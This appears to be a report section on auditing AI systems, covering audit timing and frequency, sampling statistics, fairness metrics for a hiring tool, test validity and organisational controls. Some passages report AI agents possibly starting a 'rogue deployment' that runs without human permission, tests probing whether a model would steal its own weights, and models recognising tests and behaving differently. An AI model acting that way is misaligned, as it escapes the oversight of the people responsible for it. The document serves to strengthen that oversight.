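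Auditors disagree about how much to rely on observing real use rather than testing before release. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points are sound, and auditors can work at both stages, testing before release for harms that would be intolerable even once and sampling real use to measure how often lesser faults occur.

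### Why internal use needs its own audit point

An audit before release may also come too late, because a developer's staff can use a model for months before the public does. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026. It judged the model significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest risk report. Its first general release of a model in the same class was Fable 5, in June. An audit timed to that release would have started more than three months after staff began using such a model. Inside the company, AI agents may work on its own code and infrastructure, where a fault could do damage even if no customer is involved.

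METR examined this risk by assessing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against shutdown attempts. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

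The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, whereas OpenAI had that right for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But they could redact confidential details, and any of them could have left the exercise without METR disclosing it. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgments, including which redactions to challenge.

Anthropic now runs its own check before using a model internally. It kept the first version of Mythos Preview out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen sets of tests. Some tests tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

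Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested the model enough on long tasks, and that the short window had encouraged reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The company still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it. Because Anthropic's own staff carried out the review, it is a control rather than an audit, but an outside auditor could check whether it happened and whether managers acted on the results.

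Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. The evaluators could start before a system launches. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because the evaluators would share an office and a social life with the people they assess.

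Periodic visits like METR's carry less of that risk but leave gaps. METR planned its next exercise for late 2026, so a model that staff began using in April could go unexamined for more than six months. A framework could require an outside check when a model is clearly more capable than the last one examined, or before it gets access to the company's code, security systems or model weights. Auditing every experimental version would slow research for little benefit.

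## How often to audit

After auditing the retailer's hiring tool once, the auditor has to know when to come back. A framework can use any of three schedules, or combine them:

- fixed interval: the auditor returns on set dates, such as every March
- event trigger: the auditor returns after a specified event, such as a change of the language model behind the tool or a complaint that exposes a fault
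- continuous monitoring: software checks the running tool between audits, for instance by rerunning the auditor's 200 test applications every night

Audits at a fixed interval, such as New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools, are easy to enforce because anyone can check whether they took place on schedule. But if a tool is audited in March and changes in April, the next audit is eleven months away. An audit triggered by the change would happen sooner, provided that someone reports the change. Automated monitoring can detect a problem within a day, but only if software can measure it. For example, it could detect a drop in scores but not whether recruiters read the applications they reject.

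Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the audit schedule on how fast each thing changes. They propose a deep audit once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, a review after events such as a release or a serious incident, and continuous monitoring for whatever can change overnight, such as a model's settings. They would also consider how much harm a fault could do. At the retailer, this could mean a yearly check of who may change the cut-off, a new bias test whenever the vendor switches models, and a nightly check of the scores.

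### Yearly audits and three-year certificates

Internal auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues keep the yearly audit as a baseline for frontier developers and think it best suited to governance and stable technical controls. They would reserve quarterly or twice-yearly audits for the highest-risk areas and for follow-up after serious incidents. Audits this frequent are rare even in other high-risk industries, because each one takes weeks of interviews, document requests and further queries.

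One recommendation for unexpected problems is a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Continuous auditing finds problems fastest and spares staff repeated requests for logs, but it costs a lot to build, and someone has to audit the auditing software.

Auditors can also revise their plan of what to examine more often than they carry out audits. Revising it takes few resources, mainly the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks that use AI. In August 2025, Anthropic reported attacks in which people using its model still closely directed the operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. An audit plan fixed that summer would have given too little attention to attacks carried out mostly by AI. Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly plan with periodic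 updates, for example every quarter, the minimum for a frontier developer.

ISO certification combines annual and three-yearly audits. Its AI standard, ISO 42001, covers the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The rules for bodies that issue these certificates build on ISO's general standard for certifiers, under which a certificate normally lasts three years and the holder must pass a surveillance audit every year to keep it. *The Three-Year Certification Cycle*, by the certification body Amtivo, describes the surveillance audit as a check on earlier failures, new activities and whether the management system still works. The recertification audit after three years goes deeper, much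 like the main audit before the first certificate. The rules for AI certifiers also provide for special audits, according to a summary from iTeh Standards.

Some certifiers have issued one-year certificates instead, partly to make sure clients pay for the next visit. European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects this practice and requires certificates to show the end of the three-year cycle. A customer who sees an expiry date in 2029 should therefore ask when the last surveillance audit took place.

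A three-year cycle with yearly checks is reasonable for management procedures, which change slowly. But an ISO 42001 certificate doesn't show how a particular model behaves, so it can't replace a new bias test when the vendor switches models. Regulators can also shorten a cycle they consider too long. According to the accreditation body ACHC (2026), Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has been moving its medical equipment suppliers from reaccreditation every three years to every year since January 2026.

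### How much of the time a finding is out of date

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the interval affects the value of an audit. Suppose material changes arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and an audit takes place every *T* years. The chance that no change has arrived by time *t* after an audit is e^(-rt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of the time in which the finding still describes the current system. The rest of the time, it is out of date:

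share out of date = 1 - (1 - e^(-rT)) / (rT)

With four changes a year and yearly audits, *rT* is 4 and the finding is out of date about 75% of the time. Quarterly audits reduce this to 37% and monthly audits to 15%.

Audits can also be triggered by changes. With four changes a year, the first change after an audit comes after 13 weeks on average. If the auditor completes a new audit two weeks later, the finding is out of date for two weeks in every 15, or about 13% of the time. This takes about 3.5 audits a year, so in this model triggered audits leave findings out of date slightly less often than monthly audits do, with less than a third as many audits.

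| Material changes a year | Yearly audits | Quarterly audits | Monthly audits | New audit two weeks after the first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 21% | 6% | 2% | 2% (0.5 audits a year) |
| 4 | 75% | 37% | 15% | 13% (3.5 audits a year) |
| 12 | 92% | 68% | 37% | 32% (8.2 audits a year) |

Four changes a year is a plausible rate for a system built on a provider's model. OpenAI says it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, and Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release about every 110 days. The rate in the top row is closer to how often a company might change who can stop a launch. A yearly audit works fairly well at that rate but badly at the others.

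The model depends on several assumptions:

- Changes arrive at random and at a steady rate.
- Scheduled audits take no time.
- A triggered audit covers anything else that changes before it ends.
- Someone notices every change at once.

Calling a finding "out of date" means only that nobody has checked it since the last material change. It may still be true, as it was for the Mistral model that would have stayed under a €25,000 cap after its replacement.

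AI systems often change on a schedule. If a vendor releases a new version on the first day of each quarter, the findings of a quarterly audit stay current for almost the whole quarter when the audit finishes the day after a release, but only for a day when it finishes the day before. Auditors who work to a fixed schedule should therefore find out the vendor's release dates before setting it.

Two weeks is also optimistic for a new audit. If the audit took six to eight weeks, like the rapid reviews Gomez and colleagues describe, the finding would be out of date 32 to 38% of the time, about as much as with quarterly audits. To meet a two-week deadline, the auditor would probably have to prepare the tests in advance and repeat only those the change could affect.

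### When nobody notices the change

The most important assumption is that someone notices each change. If the retailer notices only half of them, the wait for a noticed change doubles to 26 weeks on average. The finding is then out of date for 15 weeks in every 28, or 54% of the time. The retailer also spends less on audits when it misses changes, because it runs only about 1.9 a year.

Facchini found that providers publish dates when they retire or replace a model, but usually not when they change how they serve an existing one. An audit trigger can therefore catch most replacements, but it will miss many of the smaller changes.

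Changes to models inside a frontier developer can be even harder to track. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only by staff has no customers who need a stable version. The company can retrain it daily, connect it to new tools and split it into several variants without a release that would trigger an audit. A system assessed in January may be much more capable by March, even if the company judged each daily change immaterial.

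The law often lets developers judge which changes to a model are significant. California and New York require large developers to send regulators a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, but let the developers define which changes to a model require new disclosures. The EU's code of practice requires an update when a developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that a change has materially undermined its case for safety. Kwon and Casper conclude that fixed intervals are too slow for such systems and that triggers rely too heavily on the developer's own assessment.

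A fixed interval can catch changes that triggers miss. Suppose the retailer still notices only half of the changes, but the auditor also returns whenever three months have passed since the last audit. The finding is then out of date about 25% of the time, and the auditor carries out 4.7 audits a year. Quarterly audits alone would leave it out of date 37% of the time.

Monitoring can help the retailer notice more changes. If nightly tests raised the share of changes noticed from half to nine tenths, triggers alone would bring the out-of-date share down to 21%. But frequent tests produce false alarms. If an unchanged tool has a one-in-20 chance of setting off the alarm each night, the retailer will get about 18 false alarms a year, and staff may start to ignore them. A one-in-1,000 chance would mean about one false alarm every three years, but the software would miss more small changes. The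 retailer could set a sensitive threshold, repeat the test whenever a result crosses it, and call the auditor only if the repeat confirms the change.

### How many items to check

The auditor also has to decide how many records to examine at each visit. Suppose a share *p* of the retailer's rejections lack the required recruiter's check. The chance that *n* randomly drawn rejections all have the check is (1 - *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one failure is 1 - (1 - *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of catching one, the auditor needs 59 random draws if 5% of rejections lack the check, and 299 if 1% do.

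If all 59 pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of rejections lack a check. There could still be well over 200 failures among the retailer's 5,400 rejections a year. Estimating the failure rate usually takes a larger sample. In the earlier example, the auditor found no record of a check for 50 of 200 rejections, which gives an estimated failure rate of 25%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

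The formula works only if the auditor draws files at random from the whole year. If all the failures happened during three weeks in December, when the retailer used a temporary recruiter, an auditor who took 59 files from one week in March would find none. The formula also overstates the sample needed from a small pool. If the retailer had only 100 rejections and five lacked a check, 45 files would be enough.

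An auditor who visits more often can find a fault sooner without doing more checks in total. With a steady 5% failure rate, checking 60 rejections at the end of the year gives a 95% chance of finding a failure. Checking 15 each quarter gives the same chance by the end of the year and a 54% chance of finding one in the first quarter. But the retailer has to prepare for four visits instead of one.

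Auditees can also adapt to the schedule. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports simulations in which unannounced audit dates and minimum sample sizes made misreporting easier to detect.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues apply the same sampling formula to people's understanding of their own work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so staff may approve work they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues also studied public AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers left per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code. Fewer comments suggest less attention, but they don't prove less understanding, and review inside a frontier company may work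 differently.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study the records, then call in the people responsible at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain, without help from AI, what they did, why they did it and how it could fail. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to answer questions. Nobody has to explain the model's behavior in more depth than the field understands it.

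The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its right to release anything.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to catch at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
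|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

One suggestion for a modest budget is 17 audits a quarter. That is enough to detect a serious loss of understanding, but if only 5% of the work would fail an audit, the chance of catching at least one failure is 58% in a quarter and 97% over a year of 68 audits.

These figures assume that auditors choose the work at random and that failures are independent. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors pick work that shows warning signs, such as code that nobody reviewed. This should find more failures per audit when failures are rare, but the failure rate in that sample doesn't show how common failures are across the company. They therefore want auditors to choose part of the sample at random and report the results for each part separately.

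No developer has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. The meetings would take little staff time, about 100 hours a quarter for 17 meetings of 90 minutes with four people at each. Finding enough auditors may be harder, because they need specialist expertise in the field and months of access to the company. The proposal would limit the number of audits and the time each unit must spend on them.

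### What more frequent audits cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate that auditing a frontier developer at AAL-1, their lowest assurance level, could cost about $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain. They expect automation to lower the costs over time, although auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for tests.

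At those prices, an AAL-1 audit every quarter would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year. Monthly audits would cost up to $7.2 million, and they would overlap, because an audit at this level takes a few weeks to a few months.

Frequent audits also take up the time of both auditors and the auditee's staff. A sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allots 100 working days to an audit of how a developer tests for dangerous cyber capabilities. Repeating it every quarter would take 400 days a year, roughly the work of two full-time auditors. Each round would also occupy safety engineers, who may be the ones who have to fix what the auditors find. Gomez and colleagues warn that too many audits lead to "assurance fatigue".

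Both costs would be lower if each repeat audit covered only the findings that a change affects. When the retailer's vendor switches models, for instance, the auditor may need to rerun only the 1,000 sample applications.

A developer with about $1.2 million a year for audits might have to choose between four at AAL-1 and one at AAL-2. Four light audits would keep test results more current, but AAL-1 auditors can't detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice, however often they return. One deeper audit is therefore the better use of the money if the main worry is that staff ignore the safety policy, while a lighter audit at each release is better if the main worry is that each new model may have dangerous capabilities.

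## Measuring what a system does

However often auditors return, they can reach a verdict only if the audit criteria state exactly what to measure and what result is good enough. A rule that a hiring tool "must treat men and women fairly" does neither. A metric that an auditor can apply has five parts:

- quantity: what the auditor calculates, such as the share of applicants the tool selects
- population: whose cases count
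- test conditions: the version, settings and inputs of the system during the test
- uncertainty: how much the result could vary by chance, and how the verdict allows for that
- pass threshold: the result that separates a pass from a fail

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, ask for much the same when an auditor checks robustness, meaning whether a system still behaves acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. An auditor can test a claim that an image classifier is robust only if the claim is specific, for example that the classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when images contain a stated amount of random noise. Passing that test would not show that the classifier copes with fog.

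Suppose the retailer opens a new store and lowers the hiring tool's cut-off to 70 to fill the jobs quickly. The tool selects 60 of the 200 men who apply (30%) and 21 of the 100 women (21%). To meet the criterion, women's selection rate must be at least 0.80 of men's. The ratio is 0.70, so the tool fails. Each row below changes one part of the metric, and with any one of these changes the tool no longer fails.

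| Part | Original choice | Alternative | Result with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Women's selection rate divided by men's | Men's rejection rate divided by women's | 70% / 79% = 0.89 |
| Population | Everyone who applied | Only those free at weekends: 150 men and 60 women, including everyone selected | 35% / 40% = 0.88 |
| Test conditions | Cut-off of 70 | Cut-off of 65, which 100 men and 45 women reach | 45% / 50% = 0.90 |
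| Uncertainty | Judge the measured ratio alone | Fail the tool only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 0.80 | Interval of 0.45 to 1.08, so no fail |
| Pass threshold | 0.80 | Two thirds | 0.70 is above 0.67 |

There is a case for each of these alternatives. Weekend work, for example, may be a genuine requirement of the job. But if it rules out more women than men, an audit that leaves out applicants who can't work weekends will miss part of the effect it should find.

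What an auditor measures matters most when a decision has several stages. Mejia and Parker (2021), cited by Facchini, studied ride-sharing after the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request. They no longer found the discrimination that earlier work had documented at the request stage, but they found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted. Similarly, an auditor who measures only the tool's scores would miss recruiters who overrule it more often for one group.

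### The impact ratio

The figure of 0.70 is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. New York City's law on hiring tools uses this measure. Under the four-fifths guideline, a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination.

As a record of what happened at the new store, 0.70 is exact. It is a much less certain guide to how the tool would treat other applicants, because a few decisions either way would have changed it. Selecting three more women would have brought it up to 0.80. To estimate the uncertainty, an auditor can work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

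√(1/21 - 1/100 + 1/60 - 1/200) ≈ 0.22

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.70 and converting back to a ratio gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 1.08. The data are therefore consistent with a tool that selects women at less than half the rate of men, and also with one that slightly favours women. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.61 to 0.80. This would be strong evidence of a gap, but the upper end of the interval would still be almost exactly at the guideline.

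A verdict based on the measured ratio alone will often be wrong at a small store. If the tool had the same 27% chance of selecting any man or woman, one sex would still have an impact ratio below 0.80 in roughly a quarter of batches this size. Very small groups cause a further problem, because every group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects three of the five applicants from one ethnic group, another group with a 30% selection rate gets an impact ratio of 0.50.

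The framework also has to decide whether a system passes when the evidence is unclear. Under the protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), designed for auditing AI agents that do research, an agent passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its improvement over a baseline reaches a minimum useful gain. A similar rule for hiring tools would require the lower end of the interval for the ratio of women's to men's selection rates to reach 0.80. A tool that selected 30% of men and 27% of women, a ratio of 0.90, would need about 1,400 applicants of each sex to pass. Even a tool that selected 30% of both would need about 360 of each, so few single stores could pass, however fair their tool.

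A third verdict, "inconclusive", avoids treating thin evidence as either a pass or a fail. The auditor could then combine data from several stores if they all used the same version and settings. The auditor could also run a correspondence experiment, submitting pairs of applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name. This experiment can be as large as the auditor's budget allows, but it tests only the effect of that detail. A tool that ignores names could still select few women because it marks applicants down for career gaps.

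### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

The impact ratio does not reflect whether applicants could do the job. An auditor can instead compare the tool's error rates across groups, meaning the share of suitable applicants it rejects and the share of unsuitable ones it selects. The two approaches conflict when the proportion of suitable applicants differs between groups, because a tool with equal error rates will then generally select the groups at different rates.

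Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to another store, and 50 of the women but 30 of the men would do the job well, perhaps because more of the women have worked in shops. A tool that selected exactly those 50 women and 30 men would have error rates of zero for both sexes, but the men's impact ratio would be 0.60. To select 40 of each, the tool would have to reject 10 suitable women and select 10 unsuitable men.

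The same conflict arises for tools that make mistakes. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *t* the share of suitable applicants the tool selects and *f* the share of unsuitable applicants it selects. Then:

selection rate = *tp* + *f*(1 - *p*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for women and men, the difference between their selection rates is (*t* - *f*) times the difference between their values of *p*. The rates are equal only if both groups have the same share of suitable applicants, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool doesn't distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. With *t* at 80% and *f* at 10%, the tool would select 45% of the women and 31% of the men. The ratio of these rates is 0.69, so the tool would fail the four-fifths guideline even though it treats equally suitable women and men the same.

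Mathematics alone can't show which measure is fairer. Equal error rates are attractive if the retailer can tell who is suitable, but it sees only how the people it hires perform. If its managers underrate women, error rates based on their ratings will be biased too. Having recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores would help, though recruiters also have biases. Selection rates are easier to audit because they require no judgement about suitability, but a tool can do badly on them because it accurately reflects a difference between groups of applicants. The audit criteria therefore need to specify which measure decides the verdict.

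### Rare and severe failures

A hiring tool can make some mistakes and still be acceptable. For a failure such as a medical chatbot recommending a fatal dose, the auditor needs to know whether it is rare enough, even when a test finds none. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 - *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 - 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

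So 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1%. If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions about doses a day, it could still recommend a fatal dose up to 1,000 times a day. Ruling out more than one such answer a day would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real questions. If the auditor asks ten questions in 30 wordings each, and the chatbot gets either all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. The failure rate could then be as high as 26%.

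Auditors also learn little from random trials about how a system behaves when people try to make it fail. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test safeguards under strong attack as well as in ordinary use. They also think loosely structured red-teaming, in which testers improvise attacks, is essential for finding new kinds of failure. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible and may show how to fix it, but auditors can't estimate a failure rate from it because the testers chose inputs they expected to work. If even one successful attack of some kind would be intolerable, the system could instead be required to withstand a set amount of effort, such as four weeks of work by ten skilled attackers.

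### How capability thresholds differ from failure rates

For frontier models, auditors also need to know what harm a model could do, whether someone misused it or it acted on its own. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments of capabilities that could raise the risk of severe harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, automating sophisticated cyberattacks or carrying out AI research autonomously. A capability threshold is the capability level at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards or other restrictions.

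A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try many times. Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended test network in 5% of attempts. It would be an unreliable tool for professional security testers, but an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of getting in at least once. A criterion based on the average attempt would understate the danger, so the metric's definition should include the number of attempts, the amount of computing power and the tools the tester is allowed.

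When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer needs the safeguards that its policy prescribes for that level. Crossing the threshold isn't necessarily a malfunction, since the model may have done exactly what the tester asked. A result below the threshold is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the ability.

Setting the threshold requires a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and which steps the model would make easier. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes threat modelling as an iterative process that usually involves experts in the field. For example, if attackers can already find security flaws but struggle to exploit them, a test that only counts the flaws the model finds is a poor measure of the added danger.

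### Whether a test is valid

More trials make a result more precise, but they don't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Suppose the vendor reports that its tool agrees with recruiters' past decisions 90% of the time. That shows how well the tool imitates recruiters, not how well it identifies good employees. Facchini cites a study by Rhue (2024) in which commercial emotion-recognition tools gave markedly different scores to identical faces, so they cannot all have been measuring the same emotion correctly.

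The same problem affects tests of frontier models. At a meeting summarised by UK AISI, participants noted that scores on public benchmarks do not always measure risk. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, and concluded that a survey used in the case, about how staff used Anthropic's model, provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and the level of detail of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

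Ecological validity is whether a test reflects real use. If the vendor tests its tool only on plain-text CVs, it won't discover that the text extractor garbles CVs with two columns. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to state whether a test represents typical users, specialists or people with malicious intent. Details of the set-up also matter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study whose participants used "an AI writing assistant". Without knowing what instructions the assistant had received, readers can't tell whether the result applies to a different assistant.

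A capability test must also draw out the system's full ability, a process testers call elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task without tools may succeed once it can run code and correct its mistakes. Some models may recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

A developer can also undermine a test by training a model on the questions, so that a high score shows memory instead of ability. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive text that serves no purpose in the test. If a later model can reproduce the text, it was probably trained on the questions.

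### Who chooses the metrics

Lawmakers, the auditee or the auditor could make these choices. The auditee knows its system best, but it has the most to gain from an easy test. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

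Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose the metrics, how to elicit a capability and what counts as success, instead of only checking an approach the company has selected. They cite AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR (2025) says its staff contributed to the standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for companies not to retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods and for funding to continue after unflattering findings.

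Even so, an auditor may have less freedom in practice than on paper. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that frontier companies control the terms of an outside evaluation whether they pay for it or only agree to it. Those terms include how long the auditor has access, and a short period can rule out slower tests.

Freedom over metrics also makes the auditor's independence more important, because an auditor who hopes to work for the auditee could choose a lenient metric without falsifying anything. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. One question on its checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.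 According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's planned stock market listing was discussing a job there, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 does require evaluators to disclose potential conflicts more generally, so the gap is mainly in its specific questions.

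A middle course is to let the developer state its safety claims and have outsiders test them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify these claims and report publicly. The auditor then knows what to test, but a developer could pass easily by making only modest claims. The auditor therefore also needs the right to say that a claim is too weak or that an important one is missing.

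The law often leaves the details of measurement open, although prescribing one metric for everyone could make results comparable. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues tried to turn such expectations into requirements for auditing robustness. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, covering components from outside suppliers. The requirements set out what every robustness audit should address but leave the method open, because a test that suits one system may not suit another. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

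Who should decide how a system is measured probably depends on the choice in question. Whether to prefer equal selection rates or equal error rates is a question of values that auditors have no special authority to settle, so law or a public standard should settle it. The same is true of how much risk to tolerate. Methods for attacking a model's safeguards are technical and change quickly, so auditors should choose them. The auditee can point out mistakes in a proposed test but shouldn't have a veto.

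### Fixing the test in advance

Whoever chooses the metric should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise the retailer could calculate all the alternatives in the earlier table and report whichever one it passes. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns that adjusting thresholds after seeing the outcomes biases the verdict. Pre-registration prevents this by recording the questions, metrics and success criteria before the test begins.

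An audit protocol can stop a vendor from repeating a test until its tool passes. Suppose a tool that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the vendor commissions five independent tests and submits only the best result, it has a 23% chance of getting a pass to submit. Under the protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, every audit that begins uses up part of a fixed error budget, even if nobody completes it. If five tests shared a 5% budget equally, each would have to be strict enough to leave only a 1% chance of a lucky pass.

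*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues don't require pre-registration and that researchers generally recommend it, though it can cause stress and lengthen projects. Publishing the full test in advance would also let the auditee prepare for it. An auditor can avoid this by registering the metric, the sample size and the pass threshold while keeping the questions secret.

A more serious worry is that a fixed plan could stop auditors from following up what they discover. Suppose the auditor registers a comparison of men and women, then notices that the tool selects hardly anyone over 60. Ignoring this would be foolish, but an auditor who looks at enough subgroups will eventually find a gap due to chance. The auditor can report the pattern as exploratory, register a comparison by age, and run it on the next batch of applications.

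## Measuring what an organisation does and grading the findings

A well-planned test can show that the retailer's hiring tool scores men and women similarly, but not whether the retailer controls how the tool is used. A store manager might be able to raise the cut-off score to 95 without asking anyone. The retailer's controls can also work when the tool fails its test. It may garble two-column CVs, while recruiters who read every rejection find these CVs and invite the applicants anyway.

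Frontier developers face the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The classifier is separate software that screens for dangerous requests, so testing the model alone would not have exposed the gap. After disclosing it, Anthropic raised its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

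### Design and operation of a control

An auditor of an organisation mostly examines its controls, checking whether each one would prevent the failure it targets if everyone followed it, and whether people did follow it throughout the period under audit.

Suppose a developer released 40 models and updates last year, and its policy requires the head of safety to read the test results and sign off each release before launch. To judge the design of this rule, the auditor follows one release from start to finish. The auditor checks whether the rule covers versions that only staff use, whether the launch team can overrule a refusal, and whether the release software blocks unsigned versions or people have to remember the rule.

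To judge whether the control operated, the auditor needs to check all 40 releases. The list of releases should come from the software that publishes them, because the folder of signed forms omits any release that wasn't signed. The auditor finds that the head of safety signed 36 releases before launch and three a few days afterwards, and never signed the remaining one. A late signature could not have stopped the launch, so the control operated in 36 of 40 cases, or 90%.

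A control can also operate perfectly and achieve little. If the head of safety signed all 40 releases on time but earns a bonus for punctual launches, the control is badly designed, and auditors can't detect that by counting signatures.

Auditors of cloud-computing companies issue two types of report. A Type 1 report covers whether controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A developer that wrote an excellent sign-off policy in November could get a clean Type 1 report in December, even if nobody had checked any release before then. Some controls, such as a procedure for shutting down an AI agent that has escaped supervision, may not have been needed during the period. The auditor can then assess the design and watch a drill, but should not record that the control worked during the period.

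### Five measures and how they mislead

Five figures let a reader compare one year with the next or one company with another, but all of them can improve while safety stays the same or gets worse.

| Measure | What the auditor calculates | How it can improve without any gain in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Systems under a control, divided by all systems that should be | The company drops uncovered systems from its list |
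| Reviews completed | Required reviews finished on time, divided by all required reviews | Reviewers skim, or managers relabel releases as minor updates that need no review |
| Time to detect and time to fix | Days from the start of a failure to its discovery, and from discovery to repair | The hardest failures stay undiscovered and never enter the average; staff close cases without testing the repair |
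| Exceptions granted | Times managers let someone bypass a rule | Managers loosen the rule, or staff stop asking permission |
| Repeat findings | Findings that an earlier audit also reported | The auditor looks elsewhere, or the same problem gets a new name |

If the developer relabelled its four late or unsigned releases as minor updates, its completion rate would rise from 90% (36 out of 40) to 100% (36 out of 36). The auditor should therefore report the numerator and denominator of each percentage and explain any change in the denominator.

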